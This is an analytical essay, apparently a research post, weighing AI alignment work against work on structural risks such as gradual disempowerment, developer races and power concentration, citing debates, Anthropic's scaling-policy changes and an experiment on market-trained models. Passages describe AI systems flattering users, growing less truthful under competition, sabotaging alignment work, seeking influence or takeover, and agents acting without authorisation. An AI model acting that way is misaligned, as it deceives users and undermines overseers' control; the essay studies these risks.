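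Christiano thought a system was clearly misaligned if it kept its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they wanted. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and he thought the systems became less aligned because the boards failed to reach a bargain. The disagreement was partly about words, since both men thought the outcome terrible and believed better-aligned systems would make it less likely.

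They also disagreed about quantities, which agreeing on terms would not settle. Christiano thought that an owner loses very little by holding on to human values. In his example, an owner saves 95% of his income in an economy where the average is 99%, and his share of the economy falls by about half by the time it has grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps Christiano's case. On his figures, the share held by people who spend some of their wealth on living well shrinks so slowly that competition hardly threatens them.

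Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run but expected the early stages to be dangerous. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency arises within one of them, and its companies grow a little faster. The gain at any moment is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture. By the time the accumulated advantage threatens the second culture, the first culture's leaders have little power over the group, and the second culture allows a similar group of its own to grow.

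Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part, largely agreed with Christiano. He pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China account for a large share of the world economy and can regulate companies or coerce smaller countries. If these governments' AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about a coming extermination, the leaders would learn that they were about to die. He expected them to act to prevent this, as the nuclear powers have acted to avoid destroying each other. He thought reasonably effective alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk.

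One commenter objected that AI systems could be loyal but bad at bargaining, and that this could lead to war. In this scenario, leaders see their systems outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that this includes military strategy. The systems sincerely recommend threats that trigger automatically, and the resulting war moves too fast for the leaders to stop. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast that risk, and that he doubted leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to incompetent ones. The objection still weakens the second premise, because an aligned system tries to help but may still be bad at the task.

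Critch and Christiano disagreed about what the next researcher should work on. Christiano thought that aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make competition less dangerous, and he was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended. Critch thought companies would pay for alignment anyway, because they want their products to do what they ask, so he wanted the next careful thinker to work on bargaining between companies and countries. Someone who summarised the exchange leaned towards Christiano's advice for technical research, but thought it mattered more which subject a person found interesting.

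Critch also said he would change his mind and send people to alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect structural risks for at least three to five years. Arb Research's count for 2025 suggests that he was right about the neglect, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

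### Short timelines and long preparations

The third premise, that time is short, best supports putting alignment first when the structural problem is slow. If superhuman AI is five years away and gradual disempowerment takes decades, most of the disempowerment will happen after advanced AI arrives, when people may have aligned AI advisers to help them. But the first superhuman systems have to be aligned by the time they arrive. A researcher who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment could reasonably accept this argument, subject to Kulveit's doubt about whom the advisers will serve.

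Other structural problems arise earlier. A race between AI developers affects how carefully they train the first superhuman system, before any aligned superhuman system exists to help. Shulman made this point while defending alignment work. He doubted that technical research on groups of AI systems was very useful, because aligned AI could do it later and because the more important coordination problems are between humans while they are still developing AI. If he is right about the timing, the argument for solving alignment first is not a reason to put off work on the race, though diplomats may be better suited to that work than programmers.

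A short timeline also makes slow preparations more urgent, since work on a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate has to start long before work on a safeguard that takes one. Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 report, compared AI safety with climate change in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI. He said that scientists have broadly agreed about climate change for roughly forty years and the world has still not dealt with it, while AI safety does not yet have that scientific agreement. He thought people might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time, and should start preparing now.

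### Does competition come first?

Krueger's talk also contains the main reason to think that structural risk has to be addressed first. He described safety as expensive and as a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it no matter who pays. A developer that spends a year making its system safer bears the whole cost of the delay, but the whole world benefits from the lower risk of extinction. The developer will therefore spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Even if alignment research is finished and correct, the company with the most to lose from a delay may not use it.

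Keeping humans involved in decisions is one way that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. Opponents of a pause in AI development often warn of a "hardware overhang", where chips pile up during the pause and progress jumps when it ends. Krueger thought that a different overhang, created by slow human decisions, would be much larger. An organisation may need weeks to discuss a result and decide how to respond, while an AI system could act on it in milliseconds. A company that still waits for people to meet will be at a greater disadvantage as its systems get faster, much like the boards in Critch's story.

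Krueger called another part of the problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As its alignment improves, it becomes valuable, but it still makes mistakes and nobody fully understands how it works. The temptation to deploy it is then huge, and so is the danger. His example was a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the maker's own risk of dying is only one in a million. On this view, progress on alignment that stops partway could make matters worse.

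Critch and Christiano had already disagreed about a simpler version of this in 2020, while discussing research that makes AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch thought companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better research would bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so making reliability easier to achieve would give customers more reliable products.

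Suppose a company will not release a medical assistant until it gives correct advice 95% of the time. On Critch's model, a better technique lets the company reach 95% in March instead of September, so patients get the same quality of advice, only sooner. On Christiano's model, the company might decide to aim for 98% instead. If Critch is right, whoever sets the required level, whether regulators, customers or rivals, affects safety more than the technique does. Neither man offered data, and the answer surely varies between products. A company has strong reasons to satisfy its customers and much weaker reasons to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

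Krueger also offered thought experiments, but they are weaker evidence than a record of what developers have done. The best-documented test so far is a promise that one developer made and later withdrew.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version without this general commitment.

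Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes "a collective action problem" in which the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

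Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet do so itself. The policy does not cover the case that worries Krueger, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

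Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, stated the wider conclusion.

The change was smaller than the headlines implied, because the old promise had conditions. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its rules, at first only in an extreme emergency and, from the second version, also when a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since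 admitting it could mean a pause. They disliked the new version at first and later came to view it more positively, though they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepted that the company had technically reserved the right to make the change, but described it as abandoning an experiment in voluntary self-government.

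The episode only partly supports Krueger's claim. Competition did not stop Anthropic from doing safety work, and the company kept its existing safeguards. In its account of the change, Anthropic (2026) says that the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The stricter safeguards for models that could give such help had proved practical without anyone else's cooperation. Competition limited the more burdensome commitments, such as a long pause or security against the most capable states. This is roughly what one would expect if companies readily adopt safety measures that burden them little and avoid those that would make them lose their position. It gives Christiano's side a reason to keep reducing the burden of alignment.

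Technical weakness also contributed to the political failure. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests could not settle whether models had reached the thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that it is high. Slower studies remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before the studies finish. Better evaluations might have given regulators firmer grounds for making demands, as Critch had hoped technical work would do. It is difficult to put either alignment or institutions first because slow progress on each delays the other.

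Anthropic has since shown that a company can hold back without a binding rule. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

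So voluntary pauses had not ended, and investors did not immediately lose confidence in the company over this one. But a pause in general release does a company less harm than a pause in training, which the 2023 promise had also covered. A company that keeps developing its models loses some sales but can still keep up with its rivals. One day's share price is also a poor guide to what a year of delay would cost. The pause is good evidence that competition leaves developers some choice, but weak evidence that they would give up their lead.

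### Would people see it coming?

Even someone who doubts companies' goodwill may expect the world to correct course once the danger is obvious. A team member at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made this case in the comments under the group's launch announcement. When asked whether plans to avoid gradual disempowerment were within the group's scope, the team member said they were, and that some colleagues were quite worried about the problem. But the team member was less convinced that work on it was valuable compared with other things, partly because people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act to stop them, especially with help from advanced AI.

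The team member also thought the more likely versions of gradual disempowerment might lead to a future that was merely "alien" and not especially bad. Where the outcome was bad, steering history away from it seemed particularly hard. If one did believe in the scenario, the main practical implication was that a single project, perhaps run by several countries, might be a better way to develop AGI than competing companies and states. The team member was very unsure about this and said their view could easily change.

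A critic replied that many people were not seeing the problem coming, and that the AI safety community itself had been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competitiveness. More importantly, the critic argued, foresight would not be enough, because these outcomes come from social dilemmas, where each party sees the harm and still gains by continuing. The critic also thought it was a fallacy to reason that if the problem is real, other people will address it, so we need not. The critic agreed that the problem might need a lot of work before anyone could make progress on it, but thought it important enough to justify that work.

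The critic is right that foresight alone does not solve a coordination problem, and Anthropic's policy is a clear example. The company described the race to the bottom in advance and in detail, and responded by making fewer promises that did not depend on its rivals. Shulman's answer is that foresight can be enough when a few powerful parties would all die by continuing and each can see what the others are doing. That fits a race between a handful of AI developers or states fairly well, provided their advisers are honest and they can check on one another. It fits gradual disempowerment badly, because the losses are small at each step and fall first on people with little power, while the people best placed to stop the process profit from it for a long time.

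## How likely is a structural catastrophe if alignment succeeds?

A researcher can agree that foresight won't always stop a slow loss of human influence and still think the loss will rarely end in catastrophe. Tom Davidson argued for this view in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He asked how every human, including billionaires and presidents, could lose power if AI systems do what people intend.

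Davidson looked for a scenario that does not depend on misaligned AI, leaves everyone without power instead of giving it to a few people, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup carried out with AI. He knew of none that met all three conditions. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as those. Davidson agreed to qualify his statement but kept his main conclusion, that gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at misalignment and power concentration rather than an important risk in its own right.

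### Would people keep their money?

Davidson accepts that AI would end human wages, but people would still own companies, land and machines, and AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, he expects competition to push those wages close to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computing power. An AI accountant that earns $100 a day and spends $98 on chips and electricity can save only $2. If AI systems kept more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

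He also sketched a way to make this last. The state would give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income without a new government payment every year.

Kulveit replied that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people would rely on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since they already rely on it completely. A co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, and in an economy without wages everyone is in the pensioner's position. Davidson's investment scheme doesn't remove this danger, because a later government could repeal the law behind it.

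The co-author also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter replied that the same rules also excluded most AI systems. If so, the rules concentrate wealth among the people who are allowed to invest, as Davidson had predicted.

A stronger objection was that no company could grow if competition always reduced income to running costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close. He was also interested in the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between consumption and investment. An automated company might buy more computing power every year and record it all as a business expense. The tax office would see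 no income to tax, and shareholders would struggle to tell whether the new machines benefited them.

### Would people keep control of culture and the state?

AI systems may soon produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects the people who pay for this content to shape it. Some people would fall for manipulative content, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who flourished.

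Kulveit thought this view of culture was too economic, because what people read and watch also shapes what they want. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks, though their owners have almost no money and Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. A co-author replied that people already produce clickbait for money and would tell their AI systems to do the same.

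One commenter drew a more hopeful comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, partly because nobody equally witty took the aristocracy's side. AI could end that shortage of witty writers. Even if groups friendly to humans funded only 1% of AI-made content, it might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose what appealed to them. But flattery would be just as easy to produce, and a reader who can always find something agreeable may never choose to read a warning.

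Davidson was most confident about the state. Like Shulman, he thought that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would listen to truthful AI advisers and stop competing before they lost control. Kulveit doubted that these people have the power Davidson attributes to them. He thought the person nominally in charge of an institution often serves it more than commands it. For example, medieval English kings had a real say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. Today's tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch has very little say over it.

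A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to other monarchs. The closest parallel for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest. The commenter is probably right about the history, but Kulveit's example still shows that a king can keep his title after losing his power.

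Kulveit also asked whom a government's aligned AI systems would serve. If they served the state in general, officials would end up merely approving the systems' decisions. If they served a president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which he expected citizens and the rest of the state to fight. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system aligned to a state would ignore the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. But a state's goals often conflict, so an AI system that faithfully pursues security and growth could still give citizens less and less say.

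### Could the leaders make a deal?

Davidson thought the leaders' situation was very likely an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would each gain by cheating can still cooperate because they will meet again. Suppose two AI powers each gain 3 units a year by holding back. If one races ahead, it gains 5 in the first year, but then the other races too and both gain 1 a year from then on. Let *d* be the value each places on a unit gained next year relative to one gained this year. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and racing is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so holding back is better whenever *d* is greater than one half. Reasonably patient leaders could therefore restrain themselves without a treaty.

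But if one year of racing brings a permanent lead, the winner gains 5 every year and the loser can never punish it, so racing is better no matter how patient the leaders are. Davidson's optimism therefore applies to AI races in which nobody expects to win outright.

A co-author doubted the leaders' patience too. He imagined them accepting a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases. Leaders who accept it gain an advantage now, which puts pressure on more patient rivals to accept it too. He added that the parties could fail to agree on how to split the gains from cooperation, since there is often no clearly correct split.

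Davidson replied that this story seemed to involve misaligned AI, because with aligned AI a leader could hand power to a system that represented his interests. The co-author denied this, saying that circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals. But his main worry was that competition would stop companies from using costly safety methods, as discussed in the last section.

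The two men were therefore imagining different kinds of success. Davidson usually assumes that leaders who can have truthful, aligned AI will use it. His critic thinks that few companies may be able to afford it. If he is right, we can infer much less about the outcome from success in the laboratory.

### Would partial alignment last, and could the work wait?

Kulveit said the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't depend on misalignment, at least as people commonly use the word. By alignment he meant roughly that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that alignment would prevent the problem if it meant that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thought he would be much less worried even if AI met only the first, more modest standard.

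He also doubted that AI systems could stay somewhat misaligned for long. He expected companies to have millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, work on alignment during the years that gradual disempowerment would take. Systems aligned well enough to make some progress would improve their successors, which would make further progress. Systems that deliberately sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He allowed that systems might neither seek power nor care about solving alignment, but he thought humans would probably notice.

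Davidson also argued that work on structural risk could wait. People may not recognise an AI takeover or a coup until it is too late, and powerful opponents would resist any response. If people lost influence slowly, they would have time to study the problem as it happened, with AI to help them, and could respond far better than they could today.

Waiting is risky because some decisions are hard to reverse. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, and thinks it's a far better plan than asking AI to solve alignment. But he wouldn't make it the main plan, because by then people may have taken steps they can't undo, such as making the most powerful systems available to everyone. A researcher can wait for the overall problem to become clearer and still work now on whichever of these steps comes first.

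Davidson guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gave no calculation, and his wording leaves it unclear whether he was comparing it with each of those outcomes or with both combined.

The guess also implies that a person's estimate for total disempowerment depends on their estimate for a misalignment catastrophe. Someone who gives misalignment a 10% chance would give disempowerment 1%, and someone who gives misalignment 50% would give disempowerment 5%, which is 10% of the cases in which alignment succeeds.

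Some people deny that losing control would always be a catastrophe. Davidson called humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thought it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI that was better in all these respects. Under a repost of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it with the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people regret. This disagreement is partly about values, since someone who values self-government for its own sake would regret losing it even in a well-run world.

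### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson then tried to build the most convincing scenario against his own view. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt those companies' models. The AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings a large commercial advantage.

Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell more of it and put less effort into truthfulness. People find reasons to approve of what they are already doing. Some say AI systems should be free to pursue their own interests, and others adopt successionism, the view that AI should eventually replace humanity. People who object to these views start fewer AI companies, and those who do start one tend to change their beliefs to suit the company. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give them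 a small fraction of what they want and divert over 99% of the resources to the systems' own ends.

The research on language models that compete for audiences is some evidence for the beginning of this story, but the later steps are speculation.

Davidson gave several reasons why the leaders might not stop it. There would be hundreds of them, and they wouldn't expect to die, so their selfish motive to act would be weak. They might also be unable to verify a deal. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to check that it would keep its promises. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first.

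He then tried the harder version, in which researchers have solved alignment. Companies know how to make truthful AI, but stop selling it because it makes them look bad. They won't admit this to themselves, so even their owners and employees get no honest advice. The few people who still use truthful systems control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and would be outvoted if humanity voted on how to use the resources of space.

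Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still didn't think it very likely. He thought companies would have to make AI truthful wherever customers could check its answers, and that this honesty might well carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest systems, which companies could always use internally. He also doubted that culture would change so much, because it often changes when older generations die, and he did not expect that here. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

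This scenario could happen without a conspiracy or a technical failure if companies find honesty bad for business and persuade themselves otherwise. One way to estimate its likelihood is to watch whether companies keep offering models that criticise them.

### Christiano's earlier story

Davidson compared his version with partly misaligned AI to a scenario in *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano's 2019 essay. The essay gives a two-part picture of failure that Christiano thought more realistic than the usual one, in which a malicious AI system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first part, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour that can eventually cause a sudden breakdown.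 In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

Gradual disempowerment can have a different cause from the "whimper" failure that Christiano described, though people often treat them as the same. Suppose a hospital tells its AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system discourages sick people from registering. The hospital wanted healthier patients but got only a shorter list, which is the kind of failure Christiano described. Now suppose the hospital's owners want more profit, and the system closes the wards that treat people who no longer have wages. The system has done what its owners wanted, but the patients have lost the economic value that once gave the hospital a reason to treat them.

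Alignment researchers already work on the first problem when they try to make AI pursue what people want instead of what is easy to measure. The 2020 survey of researchers also counted Christiano's whimper scenario as misalignment. A researcher could reasonably say that alignment covered gradual disempowerment if every plausible version of it were like the first hospital, but solving that hospital's problem would not help the second hospital's patients.

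### Disempowerment can make takeover worse

Treating gradual disempowerment as a rival to misalignment also ignores its effect on misalignment. One of the paper's authors, replying to another critic, said he was interested in it in good part because he thought it raises the risk of an AI takeover, much as a race between developers does. He admitted the paper hadn't explained this connection very well.

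The explanation probably starts with people's economic value. A commenter on Davidson's notes observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. A co-author agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. Once an economy can run without people, a badly aligned system that controls it has less reason to spare them. Governments and companies may also come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be very disruptive, making it harder to act on warning signs.

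Davidson accepted that competition can make misalignment much harder to handle. His guess that total disempowerment is ten times less likely applies to a world where alignment has succeeded, so it leaves out the harm that disempowerment does by making alignment fail or making failure worse. An estimate of the full value of structural work should include that harm.

Mowshowitz goes much further than the paper. He expects gradual disempowerment by default even if every AI system obeys its user, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. As in Critch's story, owners who supervised their AI systems closely would fall behind those who didn't. How many owners give up close supervision depends on how much it slows their companies down. If checking a system's work takes a day a month, most owners will probably keep doing it, but if it halves the company's speed, few will.

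Mowshowitz thinks gradual disempowerment is likely if alignment succeeds, but he also thinks people have to survive misalignment first and would be lucky to face disempowerment. Thinking it likely therefore doesn't commit him to working on it first.

### Does power concentration count as structural?

Davidson found the economic and political arguments much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose power while a few kept it. He pointed out that, unlike in a coup, the elite wouldn't need to seize anything. That makes the outcome structural, like the market dominated by three firms, and it could happen even with perfectly aligned AI.

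Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described such a world in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and whoever promises the best handouts wins. People are getting richer and have little reason to complain, while a few oligarchs decide on investment and foreign policy.

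Hadshar also explained why this might last. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and helped bring down the Soviet Union by outcompeting it, but a single world power would have no rivals. If several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a deal that permanently divided the world's resources among them.

Hadshar named three routes to extreme power concentration: deliberate power grabs, economic change, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. She thought they would reinforce one another. When Qureshi suggested that deliberate actors were more worrying, Hadshar tentatively agreed, and thought we would probably end up in a world with such actors. It would therefore be wrong to count all power concentration as structural.

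Counting only part of extreme power concentration as structural still changes the odds considerably. Suppose that misalignment catastrophe and extreme power concentration each have a 10% chance, and that there is a 1% chance that everyone loses power even though alignment is solved. If only the last outcome counts as structural, the ratio of misalignment to structural risk is 10 to 1. If three-tenths of the power concentration risk also counts because it comes about through markets, structural risk rises to 4% and the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. These percentages are illustrative, and the three-tenths in particular is invented.

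Davidson's critique is therefore a stronger argument against fearing that all humans will lose power than against structural work in general. Someone who accepts all of it could still spend a career trying to keep ordinary people from losing their influence to a small elite.

### What is one more researcher worth?

A less likely catastrophe can still be the better one to work on if few people are working on it already. Suppose that each field has diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of researchers always achieves about the same amount. Going from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The value of one more researcher is roughly

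probability × tractability ÷ number of people already working.

Tractability here means how much the problem shrinks when the field grows by a given percentage. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance and 500 researchers, while structural catastrophe has a 1% chance and 50 researchers. If the two are equally tractable, an extra researcher is equally valuable in either field, since 0.10/500 and 0.01/50 both equal 0.0002. If alignment has 1,000 researchers instead, its figure falls to 0.0001, and an extra researcher is more valuable in structural work as long as it is more than half as tractable as alignment.

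The table keeps misalignment at 10% and tractability equal, and varies the rest. All the numbers are illustrative, though 500 is close to Arb Research's estimate for iterative alignment and 50 is close to its estimate for the whole multi-agent section.

| Assumption | Alignment researchers | Structural researchers | Chance of structural catastrophe | Value of one more structural researcher, relative to alignment |
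|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 50 | 1% | Equal |
| Larger alignment field | 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 2 times |
| Only research on institutions and markets counts as structural | 500 | 10 | 1% | 5 times |
| Market-driven power concentration counts as structural | 500 | 50 | 4% | 4 times |
| The same, with policy researchers counted too | 500 | 400 | 4% | Half |
| Only alignment research aimed directly at takeover counts | 100 | 50 | 1% | One fifth |

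The answer depends mostly on who counts as working on each problem. Someone who includes power concentration in structural risk should also count the lawyers and economists who study it, or the field will look more neglected than it is. Much iterative alignment is also product work, so counting only people who work directly on takeover favours alignment by making it look more neglected.

New evidence can also change the probabilities. In 2026, incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation made misalignment more concrete. If a researcher raised her estimate from 10% to 20% because of them, the value of alignment work would double throughout the table.

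The formula is least reliable for very small fields. It implies that the tenth researcher contributes ten times as much as the hundredth, which may be false if the first ten have no method and no data. Someone who thinks structural research lacks both has a good reason to choose alignment, even if she expects the two catastrophes to be equally likely.

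## Can technical researchers make measurable progress on structural problems?

Structural research has few methods and little data, so it lacks a feedback loop, which is a quick, reliable signal of whether a piece of research is working. Suppose a researcher finds a new way to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. She can train the model and compare its score with the old one's within a day. If she instead proposes a tax that would keep governments dependent on their citizens, decades may pass before anyone knows whether it worked, and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

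### Why researchers want quick results

Quick results help researchers catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. In a 2025 progress update on Arb Research's list, a Google DeepMind team reported negative results from trying sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts a model uses, on practical tasks, and gave the research lower priority. Someone with a mistaken theory of how institutions decay may never get such a definite result and could hold the theory for a whole career.

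A shared test also makes results comparable and makes it easier for newcomers to enter the field. An unknown student can beat the best published score on a public benchmark, and other people can rerun her code without having to trust her judgement. Without such a test, a field has to rely on senior people's opinions about which ideas look promising.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) explained that they chose to work on familiar failures such as deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks already give a usable measure of success on them. Work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, is much harder to judge. They also considered the choice safer, because methods are tested against benchmarks fixed in advance, so a wrong idea can't succeed just by impressing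 a human judge.

### Are they looking under the streetlight?

The opposing charge is that researchers choose problems because they are easy to measure. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem, compares them to the man in the old joke who searches for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. It claims that the strategy of working on easy problems, instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival, is the one that spreads in the field. The post mostly takes this as given and doesn't try to convince people who disagree. It adds that most people in the field probably have some story about why their own work is an exception. That may be true, but some of those stories may be correct.

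The best support for the charge is the list of assumptions behind iterative alignment, the field's most crowded agenda. According to Arb Research, the case for it assumes, among other things, that a model could not easily deceive people without practice, and that training for what people want also removes what they don't want. Someone who works on the agenda might describe the assumptions differently. These assumptions concern future systems, so a good score on today's models does little to confirm them.

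Researchers can at least test whether gains on a benchmark extend beyond it. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests of the same failure, while methods tuned to several benchmarks improved scores on one their designers had never seen. Better benchmark scores also went with better behaviour in longer simulated conversations, so a quick measure can stand in for something broader. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests are only proxies for what a model does in real use, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

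Even a good proxy doesn't answer an objection to the choice of problem. Demanding feedback may also not suit such a young subject, since early scientific work often consists of finding out what to measure, and a rule that favoured existing measures would cut that work first. But researchers can practise inventing feedback by turning a vague worry into a test without losing what made it worrying. Structural risk is a good place to try this, because commenters often call its threat models vague.

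### The case of agent foundations

A researcher who avoids structural work because it lacks feedback should be equally wary of abstract alignment theory. Agent foundations, for example, is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including how a rational system should reason about a world that contains itself. Researchers get some feedback because they can check proofs, but it may take decades to learn whether a proven theorem helps anyone align a real system.

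The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent years on agent foundations. Its supporters thought the mathematics was central to alignment and therefore worth pursuing even if results came slowly. That is a respectable reason, but people worried about gradual disempowerment can give it too. Anyone who backed agent foundations for that reason can't dismiss structural research merely because it has no benchmark. The game theory of groups of AI systems even offers the same kind of feedback as agent foundations, since its results are also theorems.

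MIRI later left agent foundations because it doubted that results would come in time. So the field did eventually hold its own favourite theory to a demanding standard, but that standard was speed, which is slightly different from feedback. A problem with poor feedback may still be worth years of work if researchers expect to have enough time.

In Arb Research's count for 2025, about as few people worked on abstract theory of aligned agents as on aligning institutions and economies. An accusation of double standards therefore fits the field less well today than when agent foundations flourished. It still fits anyone who makes an exception for theory about single agents but not for theory about institutions.

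### An experiment on market pressure

El and Zou (2025) tested one structural worry in a laboratory experiment. They asked whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win customers, votes or attention. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, takes its title from Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for coordination problems.

El and Zou took two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them real material to write about: descriptions of electronics on Amazon for sales, biographies of candidates for elections, and news articles for social media. A model wrote competing messages, such as two pitches for the same watch case. Twenty simulated people, each with their own biography and played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a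 second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

The instructions asked the models to remain truthful. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

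| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
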